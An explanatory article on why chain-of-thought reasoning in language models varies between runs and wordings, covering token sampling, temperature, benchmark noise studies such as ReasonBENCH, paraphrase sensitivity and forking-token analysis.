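# Reliability of chain-of-thought prompting: why free-form reasoning varies and what explicit rules change

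## How a chain of thought is produced, and what it means for it to be unstable

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique for getting a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers. These steps, called the chain of thought, are in ordinary language and can differ each time someone asks the same question. Often only the phrasing changes, but sometimes the model reasons differently and reaches a different answer, which makes the first answer harder to rely on. Researchers have responded with methods that tie each step to a stated rule or a checkable fact. What these methods could fix depends on the cause of the variation, which lies in how a model produces text.

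### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short strings that may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token. The program appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

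Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-support program whose next token can be one of only four actions. The model's scores for them are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Write z for a token's score and T for the temperature, a setting that controls how far the output departs from the most probable token. The probability of token i is then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

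The same four scores give quite different probabilities, rounded here to whole percentages, as T changes:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | under 1% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares choosing the next token to throwing a dart at a line. The line has length one and is divided into pieces, one per token, each as long as its token's probability. The dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, and the piece it hits is the next token. A low temperature stretches the long pieces and shrinks the short ones before the throw, while a high temperature makes their lengths more even. Greedy decoding always takes the longest piece instead of throwing a dart. Most software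 uses greedy decoding when the temperature is set to 0, because the temperature formula would otherwise divide by zero.

A model that strongly favours one token at each step can still write different text on each run, because the small chances of picking another token add up. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps. The chance of picking it every time is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. The model computes each token's probability from the text before it, so two runs that differ in one word can go on to differ in everything after it. Most of these departures change only the wording, but a few change the argument.

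The randomness comes from the sampling step. Under controlled conditions, the model computes the same probabilities for the same text. Sampling then picks a token using a pseudo-random number, which a computer can reproduce by starting from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore say that a sampled text is repeatable in principle. In practice, outputs can vary even at temperature 0. A company that serves a model to many users processes their requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round at each addition, a different order can change the scores very slightly. If two tokens were almost tied for first place, this change can swap them, and the rest of the text may then differ between runs.

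### From a prompting trick to a built-in habit

The name "chain-of-thought prompting" comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. At the time, prompts usually included a few solved examples, each a question followed by its answer. The researchers added the working. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The usual format gives only the answer, 11, while theirs first notes that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The prompt then asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. In the paper's illustration, the model outputs 27 when the example gives only the answer. When the example includes the working, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and then that 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

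Writing out the steps can help because the model computes each new token from the text so far. Once the 3 is on the page, the second sum can start from it. A longer problem also gets more tokens and therefore more computation. Mistakes carry forward in the same way. If the model had written 4, the next step would have started from 4. Wei and colleagues also valued the chain because it suggests how the model might have reached its answer, though they left open what computation actually lies behind it. They used greedy decoding, with one chain per question, so they hardly considered how a second attempt might differ.

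Another version of chain-of-thought prompting uses no worked examples, only an instruction to think step by step. The software developer Willison traces it to the May 2022 paper *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* in his *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. He describes o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, as a specialised extension of the same pattern.

Chain-of-thought prompting is now largely obsolete, because reasoning models such as o1 are trained to write long chains without being asked. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, its models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before the visible reply. Users pay for these tokens but cannot read them, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to switch them off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes thinking as always on. In the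 company's testing at medium effort or above, asking for a direct answer in the prompt did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for an older generation of reasoning models, already advised against "think step by step" as unnecessary and occasionally harmful.

Newer models also give developers less control over sampling. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and Anthropic tells them to omit it for Claude Fable 5.2. A developer who wants the same chain twice can therefore no longer simply request greedy decoding. These models still generate the chain one token at a time. Hydari and Iqbal warn against assuming that a standard model explores several lines of reasoning internally and selects one. Unless the developer has added a search procedure around the model, two chains may differ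 only because their tokens were sampled at random.

### One small inference, written twice

Take a family. Ann's brother is Ben, and Ben's son is Carl. What is Carl to Ann? A free-form chain might read:

> Ben is Ann's brother and Carl is his son, so Carl is Ann's nephew.

Nobody would object to that. Here is the same inference with its parts labelled:

> **Fact 1.** Ben is Ann's brother.
> **Fact 2.** Carl is Ben's son.
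> **Rule.** A brother's son is a nephew.
> **Conclusion, from Fact 1, Fact 2 and the rule.** Carl is Ann's nephew.

A fact is a statement about a particular case. A rule is a reusable statement that turns facts of one kind into new facts, and it applies equally to any other family. In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) make much the same distinction, using the standard example of "Socrates is a man" as a fact and "all men are mortal" as a rule. They add that the distinction isn't fixed, since a rule may itself serve as a fact for a more general rule.

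A step's premises are the facts and rules it relies on. The step about Carl has three, and together they entail its conclusion, meaning that the conclusion must be true if they are all true. Premises can entail a conclusion even if some of them are false. If Ben were really Ann's cousin, the step would still follow from its premises, and the error would be in Fact 1.

The free-form version leaves out the rule, without which the two facts don't imply "nephew". Readers supply it without noticing, and a model has to supply it too. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a typical problem states the facts and leaves the rules to the model, which recalls them from its training and may recall them wrongly. Suppose a chain ends with "so Carl is Ann's cousin". Perhaps the model used a false rule, that a brother's son is a cousin. Or perhaps it misread a fact, took Ben for Ann's uncle, and applied a correct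 rule. The short sentence doesn't show which happened, but the labelled version would, provided the labels match what the model relied on. This is the reason for rule libraries, which are stored lists that let a model look up a rule instead of recalling it.

### Three kinds of instability

Researchers do not agree on what "consistency" means. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found definitions that cover different behaviours and sometimes contradict one another. "Self-consistency" is especially confusing because some researchers use it for explanations that stay the same across similar questions, and others for a method of voting among several chains.

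**Run-to-run variation** is a difference in path, answer or score when the model, question and settings stay the same. For example, one chain about Carl starts from Ann and works down the family tree. Another starts from Carl, finds that his father's sister is Ann, and concludes that he is her nephew. The two chains reach the same answer by different paths, which is usually harmless. If a third chain ends with "cousin", the answer has changed too. The measured frequency of such changes depends partly on the settings. Novikova and colleagues caution that sampling at a high temperature can make a model look more erratic than it is, because it makes the model produce tokens it would normally avoid.

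**Sensitivity to wording** is a change of answer when someone rephrases the question without changing its meaning. "What relation is Carl to Ann?" and "Ann's brother Ben has a boy, Carl. What is he to her?" are two wordings of the same question, but their tokens differ, so the model computes different probabilities from the first word of its reply. Even with greedy decoding, it can answer "nephew" to one wording and "cousin" to the other, and repeat those answers on every run. Testing for this sensitivity takes some judgement about meaning, because a careless paraphrase can change the question.

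**Self-contradiction** occurs within a single chain of thought. For example, a model might write that Ben is Ann's brother and four lines later treat him as her cousin, or it might correctly derive "nephew" and then give "cousin" as the final answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use the term self-contradictory reasoning for the second kind, where the reasoning does not support the model's conclusion. One chain is enough to reveal a contradiction, but comparing answers across repeated runs can miss it, because ten runs might all contain the same contradiction and agree on the answer.

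### Stable is not the same as correct

Imagine asking a model ten times what Carl is to Ann. The right answer is "nephew", and the results could fall out in any of these ways:

| | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | "Nephew" ten times | "Cousin" ten times |
| **Unstable** | "Nephew" seven times, "cousin" three | "Cousin" seven times, "nephew" three |

The model that answers "cousin" ten times is stably wrong. It is probably the most troublesome of the four for a user who doesn't know the answer, because ten identical replies look like confirmation, while disagreement between runs would at least give a warning.

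Nothing in the way a model produces text rules this out. The probabilities reflect what tends to follow what in the training data, so high probability means "typical, not correct", in Aboulalaâ's phrase. The objective used in basic training does not measure whether a sentence is true. Suppose that at the decisive point, at temperature 1, the model gives "cousin" a probability of 0.6 and the correct answer, "nephew", 0.4. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "cousin" to about 0.69, and greedy decoding raises it to 1. The model is then perfectly repeatable, but it always gets wrong a question that it used to get right four times in ten. If "nephew" had had the 0.6, the same change would have removed every error.

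A chain of thought can also reach the right answer through a false step. Wei and colleagues read chains that had ended correctly and found a couple that had done so by coincidence. Mancoridis and Hitzig check whether a model evaluates its own explanations by the same standard it used to write them, and one of their checks is a "right for wrong reason" test.

The same thing can happen in the kinship example. Suppose a model uses the rule "a brother's child is a nephew". The rule gives the right answer for Carl, however many times the question is repeated. But if Ben also has a daughter, Dora, the rule wrongly makes her a nephew too. Someone who marks only final answers will count the chain about Carl as a success and won't discover the faulty rule until a question about Dora comes up.

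## How much answers vary when the same question is asked again

Researchers measure run-to-run variation by putting the same questions to the same model many times under the same conditions and comparing the results. Every repeat costs money, so papers usually report a single score per task. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) examines how much variation is missed by reporting only that score.

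### Thirty runs of the same test

The researchers ran two sets of experiments. In one, they compared ten prompting strategies using only GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model without built-in reasoning. The strategies ranged from asking for the answer outright to elaborate searches through partial solutions. In the other, they put questions directly to 12 reasoning models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek R1.

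Both sets used the same six tasks, with 50 to 109 problems in each. In Game of 24, the model must use arithmetic to turn four given numbers into 24. HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers depend on several documents. The other four tasks are college science problems, short Python programs, sonnets that must contain three given words, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The researchers ran each strategy on each task 30 times, though fewer times for some models. They used a standard temperature of 0.7 (1.0 for the sonnets) and did not fix the random seeds, because most providers don't allow it.

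In 19 of about 120 pairings of system and task, the score had a standard deviation of at least 4 percentage points across runs. Two runs of such a pairing typically differ by 4 or 5 points, as much as many of the gaps between competing methods. A few pairings varied little or not at all, but their scores weren't always good. DeepSeek R1 scored zero on the sonnets in all ten runs.

Variation on this scale can reverse a ranking. The top two strategies on HotpotQA were ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions such as looking up a document, and Fleet of Agents, which develops several partial solutions at once. The better one beat the other in only 77% of paired runs, so trying each once would fail to show the better one ahead nearly a quarter of the time. The equivalent figure for models was 88%, for o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 77% comes from one pair of strategies on one task, although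 the paper's summary presents it as if it were a general result.

### Run Noise and Global Noise

A difference of 4 points means more on a task where all systems score about the same than on one where they range from 0 to 100. Potatmitis and colleagues therefore convert every score to a common scale before they compare tasks. If x is a system's score in one run of a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all systems' scores on that task, the converted score is

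z = (x − μ) / σ

From these z-scores they define two measures:

- **Run Noise** is the variance of a system's z-scores across repeated runs of one task, averaged over the tasks. It is meant to capture run-to-run variation.
- **Global Noise** is the variance of all the system's z-scores pooled together. It is high for a system that does well on some tasks and badly on others, even if every run comes out the same.

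If a system scores z = 1 in all three runs of one task and z = −1 in all three runs of another, its Run Noise is 0 because neither task's score changed between runs. Its Global Noise is 1.2.

These are the published figures for the ten strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano:

| Strategy | How it works | Mean score | Run Noise | Global Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Gives the answer without written steps | 0.13 | 3.91 | 1.40 |
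| Chain of thought | Writes one chain, then the answer | 0.28 | 2.71 | 0.96 |
| Self-consistency | Samples several chains and takes the most common answer | 0.23 | 8.11 | 1.16 |
| ReAct | Alternates reasoning and actions | 0.30 | 4.11 | 1.03 |
| Reflexion | Criticises earlier attempts and tries again | 0.31 | 4.40 | 0.99 |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | Follows one branch of steps and backs up if it fails | 0.09 | 1.76 | 1.57 |
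| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | Keeps several branches going side by side | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Graph of Thoughts | Merges and refines partial solutions | 0.34 | 1.86 | 0.93 |
| Reasoning via Planning | Simulates future steps before choosing one | 0.37 | 2.56 | 0.97 |
| Fleet of Agents | Develops many partial solutions and keeps the promising ones | 0.45 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

The last five strategies in the table by Potatmitis and colleagues all search through partial solutions, and they have the five lowest Run Noise figures. This is evidence against their claim that search amplifies Run Noise. Depth-first search may have a low figure partly because it scored close to zero on three tasks, which left little room for its scores to vary. That can't explain the low figures for breadth-first search and Fleet of Agents, which have the two highest mean scores.

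The figures in the Run Noise column also evidently don't follow the published formula. Global Noise pools all the runs, so it already includes the variation within each task. With 30 runs of every task, Run Noise can exceed Global Noise by about 3% at most under the paper's definitions. In the table, Run Noise is larger than Global Noise in every row, and seven times as large for self-consistency. The gap in Run Noise between the noisiest and the steadiest strategy is almost 7 in the table but 0.038 elsewhere in the paper. The very high figure for self-consistency deserves particular caution. More variation between runs should widen the confidence interval around the mean score, but the interval for self-consistency is narrower than the one for plain chain of thought.

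The raw scores are safer evidence. They leave no doubt that repeated runs differ, but the table can't settle which strategy is steadiest.

### What makes the scores vary

Potatmitis and colleagues also changed one thing at a time to see what would make the scores steadier. They tried temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 with Fleet of Agents, ReAct and breadth-first Tree of Thoughts, on three tasks each. In the seven combinations of method and task where the scores varied at all, the middle half of the runs spread about as widely at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely. If random sampling of tokens were the main cause, most of the variation should have disappeared at 0.

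The researchers conclude that token sampling does not fully explain the variation. That is fair for the three strategies they tested, but they did not test plain chain of thought. Fleet of Agents randomly chooses which partial solutions to keep, and lowering the temperature does not make those choices less random. All three strategies also call the model many times per problem, so small hardware differences, which can change a reply even at temperature 0, have many chances to affect the result. How much of the variation in a single chain would remain at temperature 0 is still an open question.

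Scores rose after the researchers clarified the answer format in the prompts and repaired the programs that extract answers from the replies. Direct answering rose from 0.11 to 0.31, chain of thought from 0.28 to 0.40 and self-consistency from 0.23 to 0.41. Much of what looked like poor reasoning was therefore a formatting problem. The confidence intervals widened for eight of the ten strategies, although the researchers describe their width as essentially unchanged. The interval for direct answering grew from about 2 points to about 6. Wider intervals could come from fewer runs as well as from noisier ones, but there is no sign here that clearer prompts made the results more repeatable.

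More reasoning effort didn't help either. The researchers raised the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers for GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with ten runs at each level. The models wrote more tokens as the setting rose, but their scores changed no more than they did between identical runs. On Game of 24, GPT-5 Nano's more expensive runs tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between cost and score.

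An accurate evaluator did help. A search strategy has to judge which partial solutions are worth pursuing, and normally the language model makes that judgement itself. Most questions have no program that can make it perfectly, but Game of 24 does. A short program can work out that 24 is reachable from 3 and 8, because 3 × 8 = 24, but not from 5 and 7. When the researchers replaced the model's judgement with exact answers of this kind, all three search strategies they tested scored higher, and their scores varied less between runs. A mistaken judgement can discard the right branch early on, and whether that happens differs from run to run.

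Larger models also varied less than smaller ones from the same family. This held for GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano and for two other pairs. Some of the variation on Humanity's Last Exam may come from the grading rather than the models under test, because another language model, o3-mini, marked the answers, and its marks can vary too.

### A steady score can hide changing answers

Potatmitis and colleagues divided the variance in results on individual questions among possible sources. They attributed it first to differences between tasks, systems and questions, including some questions being harder for particular systems, then to differences between repeats, and then to the number of tokens used. Repeats accounted for only 1.2% of the variance in the strategy experiments and 0.6% in the model experiments, which seems to contradict the paper's other results.

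A repeat effect in this calculation is a shift in a whole run, as when everything goes a little better in run 7 than in run 8, so a small one doesn't show that running a test again hardly matters. If the model gets question 12 right in run 7 and wrong in run 8, and question 30 the other way round, the run as a whole hasn't shifted, and both changes count as unexplained variance. This variance is large, at 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models. Much of it is probably answers that flip between runs, since the calculation has already allowed for how each system does on each question. Potatmitis and colleagues leave the variation within single problems to future work, so the exact share is unknown.

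A stable total score can hide many changes in individual answers. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test on which it always gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. Its average score is 60, with a standard deviation of only about 3 points, but about 20 questions will change from right to wrong or from wrong to right between one run and the next. That stability in the total might be enough for a researcher comparing models, but a user who needs the answer to one of those 40 questions will get a wrong one half the time.

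### Cutting a chain short and continuing it

Repeating a whole test can't reveal how settled an answer is at a given point in the reasoning. For that, researchers cut a chain of thought partway through, have the model finish it many times and compare the endings. A natural measure of a partial chain's stability is the share of continuations that reach the same final answer as the original chain:

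stability = continuations ending in the same answer / all continuations

Suppose a chain about Ann's family ended in "cousin". A researcher keeps the first half and samples 128 continuations. If 96 of them also end in "cousin", the stability at that point is 0.75, whether or not "cousin" is correct. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the potential, which is the share of continuations that end in the correct answer. If "cousin" is wrong, the potential here is at most 0.25.

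The potential can fall as well as rise along a chain. Bachmann and colleagues measured it throughout correct solutions to competition mathematics problems that the models solved only some of the time. Depending on the model, the potential rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of these solutions. In the others, the model at some point wrote something that made the right answer less likely, but still reached that answer.

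*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a test that cuts each chain of thought after a fixed fraction of its length and regenerates the rest. Correct answers were more likely than wrong ones to reappear. An answer that reappears therefore deserves somewhat more trust than one that doesn't, but it still needs checking because wrong answers can reappear too.

Once a correct answer has appeared in a chain of thought, it usually stays. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) examined 379 points where a small model's unfinished chain already contained the correct answer. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and four new continuations were sampled from each point. All four kept the answer at 348 points, one lost it at 18, and at least two lost it at 13. At 90 of these points, the study also inserted a sentence claiming that an error had occurred and giving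 a wrong answer as the correct one. The continuations still ended correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. Because all 379 points started with a correct answer, the experiment can't show whether the model would have kept a wrong one as firmly.

### The same logic in different sentences

Someone who understands why Carl is Ann's nephew can apply the same reasoning to any other family. In *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, He, Rong and colleagues (2025) test for a similar ability with generated puzzles called LogicTree. The puzzles combine seven standard rules of inference, such as "if p then q; not q; therefore not p". The generating program replaces p and q with unrelated statements about coral reefs, olive oil or worm bins, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Each puzzle has a depth from 1 to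 8, which measures how far the inferences are nested inside one another.

Each logical structure has five versions, with the same logic but different sentences. The consistency ratio is the share of structures for which a model answers all five versions correctly. The name is slightly misleading, because getting all five versions wrong in the same way is consistent in the ordinary sense but doesn't count toward the ratio. The ratio therefore has to fall as accuracy falls.

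| Depth | Qwen3-235B, accuracy | Qwen3-235B, consistency ratio | Qwen3-235B, ratio expected if errors were independent | DeepSeek R1, consistency ratio | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, consistency ratio | GPT-4o, consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
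| 5 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

He and colleagues read the near-zero ratios at depths 7 and 8 as a sign that models can't reason consistently through complex logic. The expected ratio for Qwen3-235B suggests a milder reading. It is the model's accuracy raised to the fifth power, the ratio we would see if success on each version were independent of the others. From depth 1 to depth 5, the actual ratio is clearly higher. The model tends to get all five versions of a structure right or to struggle with several, so its success depends on the logic as well as the wording. At the greatest depths, accuracy is so low that the ratio would almost have to be zero.

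The test also allowed the reply "unknown", which was never correct, so caution lowered a model's score. OpenAI's o4-mini gave this reply so often that its accuracy was only slightly above GPT-4o's, although it was right more often when it gave a definite answer. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles of this kind, rewarding chains of thought that made the correct answer more probable. Its average consistency ratio rose from 0.01 to 0.41, higher than any other model they tested, and its accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.60. The test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, and gains on other logic tests were much smaller, at 2.5 points on one and 4 on another.

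### Changing the wording or the order

LogicTree changes the subject matter along with the words. A gentler test keeps the facts and changes only how the question presents them.

Adding irrelevant sentences is one such change. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, put up to four of them before short logic problems. The sentences came from Wikipedia, other logic problems or a list of obvious truths such as "True is not false". Across seven models, the average accuracy of chain-of-thought prompting stayed between 73% and 74%. The setting was favourable, because the prompt warned the models about irrelevant details and two of its three worked examples contained some. Accuracy fell to 62% when the researchers negated a premise with a single "not", which reversed the correct answer. Here the models failed to follow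 a change in meaning, so the drop is not evidence of sensitivity to wording.

The effect of reordering the statements in a problem depends on the problem. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses puzzles about who stands in front of or behind whom, shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), in which models decide whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, reports significant effects of order for every type of problem tested. In one type, shuffling the statements helped, apparently because the original order grouped them into misleading patterns.

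Rewording tends to lower accuracy more than shuffling does. In the puzzles about who stands where, completely rewriting the premises lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 9.1 points and GPT-5's by 11.2, on top of the loss from shuffling. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports losses of 6 to 10 points for two 7-billion-parameter models on paraphrased school science questions. Most of the changed answers went from right to wrong, but a minority went from wrong to right.

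Accuracy barely changes when about as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. When GPT-5 Mini was given distracting extra information in the same puzzles about position, it changed from right to wrong on 14.8% of items and from wrong to right on 14.6%. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) describes a similar pattern in four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, which matters to a pathologist who needs the right answer for each patient.

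Some of those answers might have changed without any rewording, because a model that samples its tokens will change some of its answers when the original question is repeated. A study that asks each version once can't tell whether rewording or sampling caused a change. To separate the two, a study can also repeat the original wording, measure how often the answers change, and attribute only the changes above that baseline to rewording.

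## Where two reasoning paths part

Two chains of thought can part at any token, usually without changing the final answer. A token is called a forking token if replacing it with another probable token greatly changes the likely final answer. Forking Paths Analysis is a method for finding these tokens by going back through a finished chain.

### Going back to every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced the method. They start with one chain, the base path, which the model writes with greedy decoding. Then they take these steps for every token in it:

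1. Keep the text before the token and list what the model could have written next: up to ten candidate tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%.
2. Put each candidate in turn after the kept text, and have the model finish the chain 30 times.
3. Have a second language model read off the final answer of every continuation.
4. Add up the answers, counting each candidate's continuations in proportion to that candidate's probability.

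The result is an outcome distribution, which gives the chance of each final answer from that point in the chain. Write pₜ(w) for the probability of candidate w at position t, and oₜ(a | w) for the share of continuations through w that end in answer a. The chance of answer a is then

oₜ(a) = Σ_w pₜ(w) × oₜ(a | w)

The published formula also weights each continuation by its probability. Random sampling already does this on average, because more likely continuations come up more often.

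Suppose a chain about Ann's family begins "Carl is the son of Ann's", and the next token could be "brother" or "cousin". These numbers are made up:

| Next token | Probability | Continuations ending in "nephew" | Continuations ending in "cousin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brother" | 0.6 | 27 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| "cousin" | 0.4 | 3 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

Before the model writes "brother", the chance of "nephew" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Afterward, the chance is 0.90. This increase of 0.32 makes "brother" a forking token.

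The same jump can be calculated as (1 − 0.6) × (0.9 − 0.1), the chance of taking the other token times the difference that token makes. The jump is large only when both factors are large. If the model had been 97% sure of "brother", writing it could have changed the chance of "nephew" by at most 0.03, whatever "cousin" would have led to. If the model is equally likely to write "Ann's brother" or "her brother", the choice doesn't change the chance of "nephew", because both lead to the same answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) uses "forking tokens" more loosely to mean key tokens that mark decision points in the reasoning, without specifying how much each one changes the answer.

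The method substitutes only tokens that the model might well have written. An implausible token, as in "Carl is the son of Ann's coconut", would derail almost any chain but reveal little about ordinary runs. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *Thought Branches*. In their decision-making tests, artificial edits to a chain of thought had small and unstable effects compared with resampling the model's own text.

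### When one name decides the answer

Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is long out of date. They used 30 questions from each of seven tasks, and analysing a single chain took about a million tokens.

In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Before token 34, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At token 34 the base path had "Mia", and almost all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Her probability was nearly 100% by the end of the chain. Yet when the researchers ran the whole question 300 times from the start, Robin Tunney was the most common answer. A reader who saw only the finished chain couldn't tell how uncertain the answer had been. The analysis identifies the token where the model went wrong but doesn't explain why the model chose it.

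A single digit had a similar effect on a physics question. The chain had set out an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer. For the first digit of the result, the model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" 29%, so greedy decoding produced 9.8.

Some forks were at names or digits, but others were at punctuation marks and function words, such as a choice between "that" and "who". In a word problem about electricity whose correct answer was 21, the likely answer became $3,528 if the chain opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it continued differently.

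*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) contains three newer examples that suggest how a small token can do this. In one, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left the birthday host out of the count. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, included the host and got the right answer. The comma had ended the phrase before the host was mentioned. The other two forks, at a full stop and at the word "The", also led to chains that left out a quantity. The examples are hand-picked, and the study did not test whether the token itself caused the omission.

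Where forks occur also depends on the kind of problem and on how researchers look for them. On competition mathematics, *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that forks occurred most often at symbols such as "=", "(" and "+". On one set of these problems, 83% fell in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resampled whole sentences instead of tokens and found that sentences containing a plan or dealing with uncertainty affected the final answer more than those containing a calculation or a recalled fact.

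Bigelow and colleagues counted forks in two ways. First, they used a statistical model to search for sudden changes in the outcome distributions along each base path. Second, they examined the candidate tokens not chosen on the base path and estimated what they call the survival rate, the chance of reaching the end without sampling one that would greatly change the outcome. If the risk is 2% at each of 80 tokens, for example, the survival rate is 0.98 to the power of 80, or about 0.20.

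| Task | What the model must do | Questions with a sudden change | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Solve word problems without answer options | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
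| HotpotQA | Combine facts from several documents | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

LastLetter has the most sudden changes, but many of them are not reasoning errors. They come at the very end, where the model settles its answer by writing it out. The survival rates also make the answers seem less stable than they are, because they describe a chain that follows the base path token by token until it reaches a fork. An ordinary run soon leaves that path through a harmless change of wording. CoinFlip, for example, has a survival rate of only 0.20, although the model was usually certain of its answer from the first token.

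From results like these, Bigelow and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5's path to an answer is considerably more chaotic than its final confidence suggests.

### How much of the chaos was sampling noise

Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of an answer. If the true chance is 50%, the share of 30 continuations that reach that answer has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the estimate can vary from one token to the next even when the true chance stays the same. The standard error falls to 3.5 points with 200 continuations and 1.6 points with 1,000.

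In *Forking Fast* (August 2026), Bigelow, Zur and colleagues repeated the analysis with far more samples. They gave 100 multiple-choice questions to two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For every question they sampled 200 continuations per candidate, at each token for Llama and at each sentence for the reasoning model, whose chains are much longer. The models generated about 1.77 billion tokens. For two of the questions, the researchers sampled up to 1,000 continuations.

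With that many samples, most of the jumps disappeared. The outcome distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, with sharp changes at only a few points. The remaining noise halved when the number of samples quadrupled, as pure sampling error should. On the two most heavily sampled questions, it was within 2% of what chance alone would produce. Much of the apparent sensitivity to every token therefore came from taking too few samples.

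This changes the picture of chaos, but the forks remain. The shift from Robin Tunney to near-certainty about Mia Sara is far too large to be sampling error from 30 continuations. The smaller changes in the 2024 results are more doubtful. Bigelow and colleagues reported that their detector raised false alarms on nearly flat curves, and that they tried to correct these by hand. They also found that many of the clearest change points were at tokens to which GPT-3.5 had given a high probability. If the outcome distributions were exact, such a token could hardly change the answer, so some of these change points were probably noise or lay slightly away from the real fork. Nobody has rerun the GPT-3.5 chains with hundreds of samples, so it is unknown what share of the change points are false alarms.

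The answer can still be undecided when the curve is smooth. If the distribution stays at 60% "nephew" and 40% "cousin" for fifty tokens, none of those tokens is a fork, but two continuations from any of them will still end in different answers 48% of the time, because the answer is decided later.

Because the curves are mostly smooth, neighbouring positions carry much the same information, and a statistical model can pool them. In *Forking Fast*, pooling made 30 continuations at every fourth token about as informative as 100. But the pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones at the forks that mattered most, which moved the distribution by at least 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Analysing only every sixteenth token largely misses the forks.

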